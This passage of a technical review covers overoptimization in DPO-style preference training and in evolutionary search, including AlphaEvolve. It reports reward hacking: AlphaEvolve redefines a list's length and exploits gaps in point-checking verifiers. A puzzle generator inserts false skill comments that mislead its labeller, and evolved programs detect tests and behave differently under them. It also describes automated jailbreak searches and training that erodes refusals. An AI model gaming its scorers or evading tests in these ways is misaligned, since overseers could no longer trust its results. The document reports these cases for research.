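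How a real network generalizes determines where the free probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues examined this in a toy tree with three choices at each of three steps, which gives 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three sequences and then trained it on a single comparison between two of them. DPO and two related losses moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside the comparison, while the two compared sequences often lost probability. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions.

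They also suggest why a small β makes matters worse. A language model's next-token scores can be read as estimates of how well the text will turn out after each token. The estimate for a partial text combines the estimates for all possible next tokens, including tokens that never follow that text in the training data. As β shrinks, the combination approaches the maximum, so a single overestimate for an unseen token can dominate.

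### Measuring overoptimization without a reward model

Beyond these examples, Rafailov and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of overoptimization in DPO and similar methods. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, from the TL;DR dataset. Each model first learned to summarize by ordinary fine-tuning. They then used seven values of β and three losses, which differ in how they treat the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers:

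- DPO always gains something from a larger gap.
- IPO penalizes the squared distance between the gap and 1, so it also discourages overshooting.
- SLiC stops pushing once the gap reaches 1.

GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, and the win rate stood in for true quality.

With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. With a small β, which allows a large divergence, most runs did best after about 25% of the data and then got worse. The decline began before any pair was repeated, so repetition cannot explain it.

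The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest for a given β and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO does better because it sets a finite target for the gap between two answers. If raters compared a pair only once, the recorded preference is 100%, which the Bradley–Terry formula can match only with an infinite gap, so DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart at any β.

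The reinforcement learning law that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 also described these curves well, with win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection.

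Measures that developers can check during training were poor predictors of summary quality. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had almost no relation to how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs of answers. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss predicted win rate no better. A model can keep getting better at fitting the comparisons while its summaries get worse.

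Length accounts for part of the error. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a model's own summaries predicted their implicit reward best for the smallest model and for runs with tight KL budgets. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. Penalizing length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse, so these methods exploit other features too.

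GPT-4's judgement is itself a proxy, and the main experiments cover one task and one family of models. The same paper found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with the newer Gemma 2 2B on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts β for each preference pair, because a single value is rarely right for all of them. The method estimates whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the preferred answer more clearly from the rejected one, then changes β in that direction. It outperformed most of the DPO variants it was compared with on general chatbot benchmarks. But clearer separation only means a better fit to the labels, so the method cannot detect labels that reward the wrong thing.

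### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO often makes preferred answers less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows as intended, but both lose probability, and other answers gain it. This is harmless if those other answers are as good as the preferred one.

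Direct preference optimization can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. In one study, training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the gain went to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

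They trace this to how a network represents words. The score of each possible next word is the product of a vector for that word and a hidden vector for the context. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector towards the difference between the two words' vectors, and that difference leaves out whatever the words have in common.

In a one-dimensional version, "Yes" is at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2 on a scale of agreement. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training the model to prefer "No" raises the hidden value, towards "Yes". The starting probabilities are 80% for "No" and 10% for each of the others. After the hidden value rises by 2, they are 13% for "No", 0.2% for "Never" and 87% for "Yes". The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8 to 59, so the loss has fallen. The comparison showed only that "No" is better than "Never", but the update favored less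 negative answers in general.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's hidden vectors. It adds up the vectors along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. Preferred answers lost more probability when the pairs had higher scores, and became more likely when the scores were low. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

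Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two replies to each request from each model, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity prevented the drop. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

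Some loss of probability is unavoidable, however. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its typical output. The average of ln(π_θ/π0) over the base model's own output equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative as soon as the model changes at all. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this loss of probability, win rates rose with moderate losses and fell only with larger ones.

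Later work has tried to establish when displacement happens. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a single step on the average loss makes an answer more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model currently implies. At the start of training every implied chance is one half, so this rule would favour any answer that wins more often than it loses. Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments show that a network trained on actual pairs can depart far from this rule. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that answers in the test data also lose probability, not only those in the training pairs.

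Cho and colleagues changed the DPO loss to limit how far the preferred answer's probability can fall. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the trained and base models' probabilities. Driving the rejected answer's probability to zero then lowers the loss by only a limited amount, and any further improvement must come from the preferred answer. For an equal mixture and a single pair, they prove that the preferred answer keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss keeps falling.

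A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 on an instruction-following benchmark when trained with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3 and 72.7. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences could partly be due to chance.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to protect against errors in the fitted reward. They add a χ² penalty, the one that InferenceTimePessimism uses when selecting among samples. The only change to DPO, apart from clipping extreme values, is a new implicit reward:

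r_θ(y) = β·(π_θ(y)/π0(y) + ln(π_θ(y)/π0(y))).

For outputs that have become much more likely, the ratio outweighs its logarithm. Raising an output's probability by a factor of 100 then takes a reward gap of about 100β instead of 5β. If true quality lies in a range of width R, the new optimum makes no output more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as under the base model, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11. With an exact fit, the result still reweights the base model by score alone, but the weight eventually grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially.

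The main theorem compares the trained model with any other model π*. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained model's average quality falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

V·e^(2R)·√(C·ln(N/δ)/n).

Here N is the number of candidate models, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, V limits the gaps in implicit reward, and C is the coverage coefficient from the best-of-n bound. C is small if the base model often produces the outputs that π* favours. The trained model is therefore nearly as good as any model whose outputs the data cover well. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all candidate models, so poor coverage of one bad model can make the guarantee useless.

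The theorem assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the compared answers came from the base model, and that the network can represent the optimum. The factor e^(2R) is already about 22,000 at R = 5, so the bound is more useful for showing how the shortfall shrinks with more data than for estimating its size.

An example from the paper shows what the stronger penalty does. The base model gives a safe answer with quality 0.5 half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 0.5%, and one has quality 1 while the other has quality 0. The remaining answers are worthless. A set of 100 comparisons has a 13% chance of including neither rare answer. The data then cannot show which of the two is good, and the fitted reward has to guess. With β = 0.1, an exact fit gives:

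| Penalty | Safe answer | Rare answer that the fitted reward favours | Average quality if the guess is wrong | Average quality if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (DPO) | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| χ² and KL | 93% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

After a wrong guess, DPO ends up below the base model's average quality of 0.26. Raising β to 0.2 would improve its result to about 0.42, still below the new method's. But if the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, DPO averages 0.50 and the new method 0.48. The stronger penalty protects against the worst case but removes most of the benefit when the fitted reward is right.

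The protection mattered most under aggressive training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR data and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | With the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
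| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

The difference at the usual setting (first row) is within the noise. DPO collapses at the smaller β, while the new method hardly changes. However, the new method's win rate also fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05.

The assumption about where the answers came from often fails. For example, models including GPT-4 wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons that developers use to train much smaller models. Barla and colleagues drop the assumption by using an ensemble. They split the comparisons into separate parts, train a lightweight version of the model on each, and give every answer roughly the lowest probability that any version assigns it. To sample from this distribution, they draw an answer from one version and accept it less often the lower the probability another version assigns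 it. Prompts therefore take longer to answer when the versions' probabilities differ more.

They prove a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the comparison model, but the proof is limited to a lookup table with finitely many prompts and answers. In practice, the method improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. As with ensembles of reward models, taking the lowest value removes only errors on which the versions differ. The versions all start from the same network, so they may well generalize to unseen answers in the same wrong way.

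### Fixed comparisons and fresh samples

Unlike PPO, ordinary DPO does not learn from outputs the model generates during training. In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods such as DPO need comparisons covering every model training might reach, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best one. Raheja and Pochhi connect this with experiments in which PPO outperformed DPO when the comparisons were not diverse.

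Raheja and Pochhi attribute the difference to exploration, but that can be only part of the reason. PPO usually relies on a reward model trained beforehand, so new answers add no information about what raters prefer. But they let training measure and penalize the KL divergence on outputs the model actually produces. In the three-output example with a uniform base model, the distribution (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a KL divergence of 0.41 nats and (0, 0, 1) has 1.10. A KL penalty computed on fresh samples therefore breaks the tie in the loss and selects the base distribution, which is sensible when the labels carry no net information. Hybrid Preference Optimization, another method the survey covers, combines the DPO loss on fixed comparisons with this kind of penalty.

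The penalty cannot correct a wrong score, so if the reward model overrates y3, sampling y3 more often will only reinforce y3. Huang, Zhan and colleagues cite a result that, for a simplified class of models, PPO needs comparisons that cover every candidate model, as DPO does.

Correcting the score requires fresh labels as well as fresh samples. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates pairs with the current model, has raters or a scoring model label them, and trains on the result. Once the model starts to produce y3, the rater or scoring model compares it with y1 or y2, and the training data then constrains its probability. However, any bias in the labels remains, and each round of training can amplify it.

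Training on the model's own answers is not enough unless they are sampled again as the model changes. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, all the pairs came from the model as it was before training. That version seldom gave harmful replies, so few pairs contrasted one with a refusal. Training made harmful replies more common, so a second round of sampling would have found many more of them, and the labels would have favoured the refusals.

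## Evolutionary selection across generations

Evolutionary search also works in rounds, but it gets new candidates by altering the survivors of the last round instead of retraining a model. In each generation, a program scores every candidate in the population, selects some as parents, copies the parents until the population is back to its original size, and mutates some or all of the copies with small random changes. Selecting and copying act as conditioning, but mutation does not.

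### Three selection rules

Truncation selection keeps a fixed top share θ of the population and copies the survivors equally. Each survivor has a weight of 1/θ, and all other candidates have a weight of zero.

Tournament selection draws τ candidates at random, copies the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the new population is full. Each tournament is best-of-n with n = τ and the current population as the base model, so a candidate with score u gets weight τ·F(u)^(τ−1), where F(u) is the share of the population scoring u or less.

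Fitness-proportional selection copies each candidate with probability proportional to its score, which must not be negative. A candidate with score u has weight u/Ū, where Ū is the average score.

All three rules reweight the current population using only each candidate's score, but they differ in how hard they select. Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the parents' average score exceeds the population's. With normally distributed scores, the intensity is 1.40 for keeping the top 20%, 0.56 for tournaments of two and 1.35 for tournaments of seven. For fitness-proportional selection, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. If scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the intensity is 0.1, and adding 90 to every score reduces it to 0.01. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and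 Deb derived growth rates and convergence times for fitness-proportional selection, tournaments and two other rules, and checked them by simulation.

### Repeated selection without mutation

If candidates keep their scores and nothing mutates, the weights from successive generations multiply. Three rounds of keeping the top 20% leave the top 0.8% of the first population. Repeated tournaments compound as repeated best-of-n does, and t rounds of fitness-proportional selection give a weight proportional to uᵗ. A product of functions of the score is still a function of the score, so the whole process still amounts to conditioning the first population on score, and it can never produce a candidate which that population lacked.

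In a finite population this holds only on average, because chance also affects which candidates get copied. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, study this effect, called genetic drift, for fitness-proportional, tournament and rank-based selection. Suppose a population of 100 contains two kinds of candidate in equal numbers, all with the same score. Under fitness-proportional selection, one kind will take over after about 140 generations on average.

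Scores may also vary from one evaluation to the next. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011), in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, show that the selection rule then determines which feature of a candidate's score distribution matters. In their example, a player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the results, but loses everything on a 4. Each candidate is a target total at which the player stops.

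| Target | Chance of reaching it | Average score | Rule that favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 6.3 | Keep the top 50% |
| 16 | 40% | 7.0 | Fitness-proportional |
| 22 | 29% | 6.9 | Keep the top 10% |

In an infinite population without mutation, fitness-proportional selection multiplies each candidate's share by its average score every generation, so the candidate with the highest average comes to dominate. Keeping the top 10% instead favours the candidate with the highest 90th percentile, which may be the one whose scores vary most. Tournament selection has no fixed target and can cycle, for example when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

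### Mutation moves the distribution

Let M(y′, y) be the probability that copying and mutating parent y′ gives candidate y. The next population is then

π_{t+1}(y) = Σ_{y′} π_t(y′)·w(U(y′))·M(y′, y).

The weight on a candidate y now contains its parent's score instead of its own, so how common y becomes depends on the scores of the candidates that can mutate into it. Its own score matters only in the next round. If two candidates have equal scores but only one is a short mutation from the current survivors, that one becomes more common. Shared parameters have a similar effect in policy-gradient training, where an output can gain probability because it resembles high-scoring ones.

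The next round selects from this new distribution. The distribution can have a different quality curve from the first population's, and it can include candidates that the first population would never have contained.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates the two effects. Let z be any property of a candidate, scale the weights to average 1, and let Δz be the average difference in z between a parent's children and the parent. The children's average is E[w·(z + Δz)]. Subtracting the original average E[z] gives

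change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E[w·Δz].

The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is the only term under pure conditioning. The second term is the effect of transmission from parent to child. When z is true quality, this term is usually negative, because random changes to a good candidate harm it more often than they help it.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with a simpler formula, R = h²·S. S is how far the selected parents' average score is above the population average, and R is how far their children's average is above it. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in scores that children inherit.

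Suppose children inherit true quality, mutation has no average effect on it, and every scoring adds fresh, independent noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed, the Gaussian split applies to the selected parents, with k = Var(V)/Var(U), and the Price equation gives

change in average quality = Cov(w, V) = k·Cov(w, U) = k·S.

The breeder's coefficient is therefore the same k that divides a gain between quality and error under conditioning.

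In the standard example, quality and error both have variance 1, so scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. When the program keeps the top 20%, the parents' average score is S = 1.40 × 1.41 = 1.98 above the population's. Their children's average is only R = 0.99 above it, because the other half of the parents' advantage came from error, which the children do not inherit.

Selection also uses up variation. Keeping the top 20% reduces the variance of quality from 1 to 0.61. Without mutation, the second generation gains only 0.67, and ten generations gain roughly 4 in total, even in a very large population. If mutation restores the lost variance after each generation without lowering the average, every generation gains 0.99, for a total of 9.9 over ten generations. The first population would produce a candidate of that quality about once in 5 × 10²² draws. With 1,000 candidates per generation,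 the ten generations require 10,000 scorings. Drawing 10,000 candidates from the original distribution and keeping the top scorer would give a quality of 2.7 on average.

Harmless mutation is a generous assumption. Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, analyse a model suggested by Esteban Real in which a child's quality equals its parent's plus a normal random change with mean −δ and variance 1. If there is no noise and a single parent gives way only to a better child, the average gain per child is

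φ(δ) − δ·(1 − Φ(δ)),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The gain is 0.40 when δ is 0, 0.083 when it is 1 and 0.0004 when it is 3. Progress slows sharply but never stops, because the parent survives whenever the child is worse. In the standard example, children replace all their parents, so mutations that lower quality by an average of 0.99 would cancel the whole gain.

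### Fresh error disappears, inherited error accumulates

Some errors pass from parent to child. For example, if a prompt contains an instruction that makes a judge overrate its outputs, copies of the prompt will contain that instruction too. The table shows the standard example after ten generations of keeping the top 20%, for different inherited shares of the error variance. The calculation assumes that mutation restores the original spread of quality and of inherited error in each generation and leaves the two uncorrelated.

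| Error | Average quality | Average error of the children | Average score of the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Half fresh, half inherited | 9.9 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| All inherited | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |

Every row has the same total error variance, so selection in each round is equally accurate across rows and produces the same quality. Only the overstatement differs. Scoring the final candidates again would expose luck in their recorded scores, but not the 9.9 points of inherited error, which would appear in every new score.

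Resemblance between parents and children doesn't separate true quality from proxy error either. A breeder who estimated heritability from scores alone would get 50%, 75% and 100% in the three rows, with the highest estimate for the population whose scores are most inflated.

The even split in the last row depends on mutation adding as much variation in quality as in error. If quality is close to its maximum and its variance falls to 0.1 while the variance of inherited error stays at 1, quality makes up only one-eleventh of each further gain in score.

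A single exploit can spread much faster. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 carries an exploit that always puts it in the top 20%, and its children inherit the exploit. Each generation multiplies the share of carriers by five, so the share rises from 0.1% to 62.5% after four generations, and every candidate is a carrier after the fifth. If carriers have a true quality of −5, the population's average true quality is then −5, however high its scores are.

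Suppose instead that a random fault gives an equally high score in one in every 1,000 scorings. The candidates it helps make up 0.5% of the parents, but only 0.1% of their children benefit from a new fault, so the proportion of candidates with faulty scores never grows across generations.

Mutation can also break an exploit. If half the copies lose it, the exploit's share still grows 2.5-fold per generation, and it dies out only if more than 80% lose it. Mutation can create exploits too. If one mutated child in 100,000 acquires this exploit, a search with 1,000 children per generation has a 10% chance of finding it within ten generations and a 63% chance within a hundred.

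Children can also inherit a tendency to have unreliable scores. In the dice game, a child inherits its parent's target of 22 but not the parent's lucky roll, so it gambles in the same way.

### When elites keep an old lucky score

Many evolutionary algorithms use elitism, which copies the best candidates unchanged into the next generation so that the search can't lose them. To save computation, the program may also keep their old scores. Noise in a score that rescoring would have removed then stays for as long as the candidate survives.

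Suppose every candidate has a true quality of 0, scoring noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each generation has 100 new candidates. The best recorded score averages 2.5 after one generation, 3.2 after ten and 3.9 after a hundred, although true quality has not improved. If a child with a true quality of 1 appears after ten generations, it has about a 1.3% chance of beating the record. If the elite candidate holding that record were rescored, the child would have a 76% chance of beating it. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, report a related failure in language-model agents, whose scores rise across rounds without real improvement.

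Scoring the elites again can make matters worse, though it seems the obvious remedy. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a search that keeps one string of n bits and replaces it with a mutated child if the child scores at least as well. The true score, LeadingOnes, is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips bits in the copy that the program scores.

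For strings of n bits, the search provably reaches the best string in a time proportional to n² if it doesn't re-score the parent, even when noise affects a constant fraction of scorings. Earlier work had shown that with re-scoring, the time grows faster than any polynomial unless noise affects at most about ln(n)/n² of scorings. In experiments with 512 bits and noise in roughly one scoring in 512, the version without re-scoring found the best string in every run. The version with re-scoring never found it within the time limit, and its best strings averaged 59% of the maximum score.

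An inflated score does little harm here because a string whose true score matches it is close by. If noise made one zero count as a one, flipping that bit produces such a string. Re-scoring allows a different error, because a good parent can happen to score badly and be replaced by a worse child. This happens often near the optimum, where most mutations produce worse children.

The opposite result holds when a lucky score is easier to find than a real improvement. In *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) score each string by its number of ones but give a few randomly chosen strings a bonus of random size. The bonus is permanent, so re-scoring the same string cannot remove it, but a mutated copy does not inherit it.

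A search that keeps the better of parent and children gets stuck on a string with a bonus. It could escape by finding a string with enough additional ones, but it usually finds one with a larger bonus first. This string typically has fewer ones, and its score is even harder to beat. For exponentially or normally distributed bonuses, the time to get close to the all-ones string grows faster than any polynomial in n. A search that always discards the parent loses the bonus with it. With a suitable number of children per generation, it reaches its target score in time proportional to n·ln n.

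The size of the errors is crucial. Lengler and colleagues note that if all bonuses are equal, keeping the parent slows the search by a factor of at most about n·ln n, because among strings with a bonus, more ones still means a higher score.

### How often to score each candidate

In a model from 1995, Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, predict how noise weakens selection. For normally distributed quality and noise, a tournament of size τ raises average quality by

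e_τ·Var(V)/√(Var(V) + Var(X)),

where e_τ is the average maximum of τ standard normal draws. This is the breeder's equation with the selection intensity of a tournament. They tested the model on the problem of maximizing the number of ones in a string, and it accurately predicted the speed of convergence for many tournament sizes and noise levels.

Noise slows the search most near the end, when little variation in quality remains. For 100-bit strings in which half the bits start as ones, with tournaments of two and recombination that keeps the bits independent, the formula gives about 24 generations to reach 99% ones without noise. Noise with the same variance as the initial quality doubles that to about 48.

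Scoring each candidate r times and averaging the scores divides the variance of fresh error by r but does not reduce inherited error. It also leaves fewer generations for the same budget. *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, an early analysis of this trade-off, found that evolutionary search is sometimes more efficient with less accurate scores.

The table shows why the answer varies. It assumes that quality has variance 1, fresh noise has variance 9, and the search keeps the top 20% each generation. The budget allows 100 scorings for each place in the population, and mutation restores the variance of quality. The last column also assumes that mutation lowers average quality by 0.5 per generation.

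| Scorings per candidate | Generations | Total gain, harmless mutation | Total gain, harmful mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 44.3 | −5.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 29.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 19.4 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

If mutation is harmless, scoring more than once is always a waste, because more generations help more than cleaner scores do. If mutation is harmful, each generation must first make up for the damage. Selection on a single noisy score is too weak to do that, and four scorings work best.

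Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, argue for more generations when noise is high and the budget is fixed. They reason that candidates near the cutoff are the hardest to rank because their true qualities are almost equal. To rank two candidates correctly 95% of the time, a program must score each about five times if their qualities differ by one standard deviation of the noise, but about 540 times if they differ by a tenth of that.

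Wang and Lu's method scores most candidates only once and replaces the hard cutoff with partial weights. A candidate with a 40% chance of belonging among the best gets 40% of a full weight. The method estimates these chances by simulating many rankings, using noise measured from a few repeated scorings. It improved results where noise often changed the ranking but weakened selection where rankings were already reliable, so Wang and Lu added a test that switches back to the ordinary algorithm.

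Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that, on a noisy version of LeadingOnes, scoring each candidate more times first reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial, then makes it exponential again. They also construct problems where no fixed number of scorings works but a larger population does, and one where only adapting the number of scorings during the search works.

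Population size involves a similar compromise. In Lengler and Ravi's model without noise, a population of one makes the fastest progress per child, because a larger population uses many of its mutations on weaker parents. When scores are noisy and retained, their experiments confirm Real's observation that progress is fastest at an intermediate size. A larger population makes the search less dependent on one candidate's lucky score, but beyond some size the loss from mutating weaker parents outweighs that benefit.

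## Evolutionary search with language models

Random edits break most programs, which long limited evolutionary search on code. Newer systems have a language model write the edits instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best known, and open-source systems such as OpenEvolve work similarly.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns a score. In each round, the system shows a language model some of the better-scoring programs and asks for a new version. It then scores the new program and uses high-scoring programs as starting points in later rounds.

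Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. The evolved programs usually searched for a solution instead of writing one down directly. Each search had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and the program's score was that of the best solution it found.

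One call to the language model can therefore start a low-compute search through millions of objects. If 2,000 programs each try a million objects, the scorer evaluates two billion, so the search can find even a very rare scoring flaw. Later programs also start from the object that exploits such a flaw and inherit its error.

### Why a language model finds different flaws

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had written its own list class, which "updated the meaning of length."

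In Python, a class can define what the built-in length function returns for its objects. If a scorer uses that function to measure a list, an object of such a class, submitted in place of the list, can return any number. This trick doesn't require modifying the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve can't do.

Random mutation would almost never produce this trick. If the trick takes 60 characters, each one of 95 possibilities, random typing would produce it about once in 10¹¹⁸ attempts. Selection couldn't assemble it one character at a time either, because a half-written class usually crashes. A language model was trained on many complete classes, so it can write one in a single edit. If one in 1,000 of its edits contained the trick, a run of 2,500 programs would have a 92% chance of producing it.

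Random mutation can still find surprising exploits when small steps lead to them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts an experiment that evolved electronic circuits on real hardware. Some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from the air. In another experiment, researchers tested self-copying programs in isolation and discarded any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying during the test. Partial versions of these exploits presumably scored a little better, so selection could build them gradually.

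A language model can also help find flaws before a run. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent that checks each experiment for known kinds of reward hack. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common hacks, but new ones still often emerged during the search.

### How evolved candidates have fooled their scorers

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the verifier instead of solving the problem. Some gaps arose because the verifier checked a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. For example, a verifier might test whether a function is positive at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of those points but is negative over half the interval. Other gaps came from unreliable answers by cheap language models used in the setup.

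Making a score easier to optimize can add proxy error. One mathematician in the user study wanted a construction using as few hyperplanes as possible. An all-or-nothing score didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so the AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit for nearly complete constructions. The mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." The team responded with a large penalty for anything left uncovered, so that complete constructions would still score best.

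Scorers can also mishandle missing results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In early runs, the search sometimes favoured extremely long prompts that crashed the server, because the scorer counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure reduced the problem.

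When another language model scores candidates, text within a candidate can mislead it. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and tries to cover every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't involve. The labeller copied the listed skills, so the collection looked diverse even though much of the code was simple and unrelated to its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

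Rainbow Teaming evolved jailbreak prompts and kept an archive of the best one in each of many categories. It scored each prompt by a reward model's estimate of the probability that the target model's response was unsafe. Mutation produced prompts so unusual that the reward model misjudged safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. A judge that compared responses with each other was harder to fool than one that scored them individually.

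### Held-out tests in the Gemini probe search

The main AlphaEvolve experiment by Kramár and colleagues shows how much a rising score can overstate progress. They wanted better probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. AlphaEvolve started from a standard design called an attention probe and generated and scored about 2,500 designs.

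The score on validation data improved sharply early on, but Kramár and colleagues believe that much of this gain was luck. Training the same design from different random starting points gives probes of varying quality, and the search had selected lucky runs. Scores on separate test data improved less than scores on validation data. Averaging each design's score over several training runs reduced the noise.

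Averaging can't correct for what a score leaves out, and the score in this search left out jailbreaks and false alarms on ordinary long prompts. The table compares the starting design with one from the end of the search, with all figures in percentages.

| Error on test data | Starting probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack prompts missed | 87.9 | 4.8 |
| Short attack prompts missed | 10.0 | 9.7 |
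| Newly written jailbreaks missed | 43.4 | 27.6 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Overall weighted error | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The evolved probe was better overall, mainly because it detected attacks in long prompts. But it missed more known jailbreaks and raised more false alarms on long prompts, neither of which counted in the score. Newly written jailbreaks didn't count either, yet the probe improved on them, so leaving something out of the score doesn't always make performance on it worse.

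Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, checking measures that the search doesn't optimize, and fixing the scorer before each larger run.

### Evolution and independent sampling at equal cost

Evolutionary search should have an advantage over best-of-n because it can build on good programs, while best-of-n only draws from a fixed distribution. Two studies from IBM Research tested how much this matters. Both ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with GPT-5 mini writing the programs. Each system ran 40 times per task, with 200 rounds per run.

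*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared the systems mainly with each other. The ranking depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run but the highest score for the best of 40 runs.

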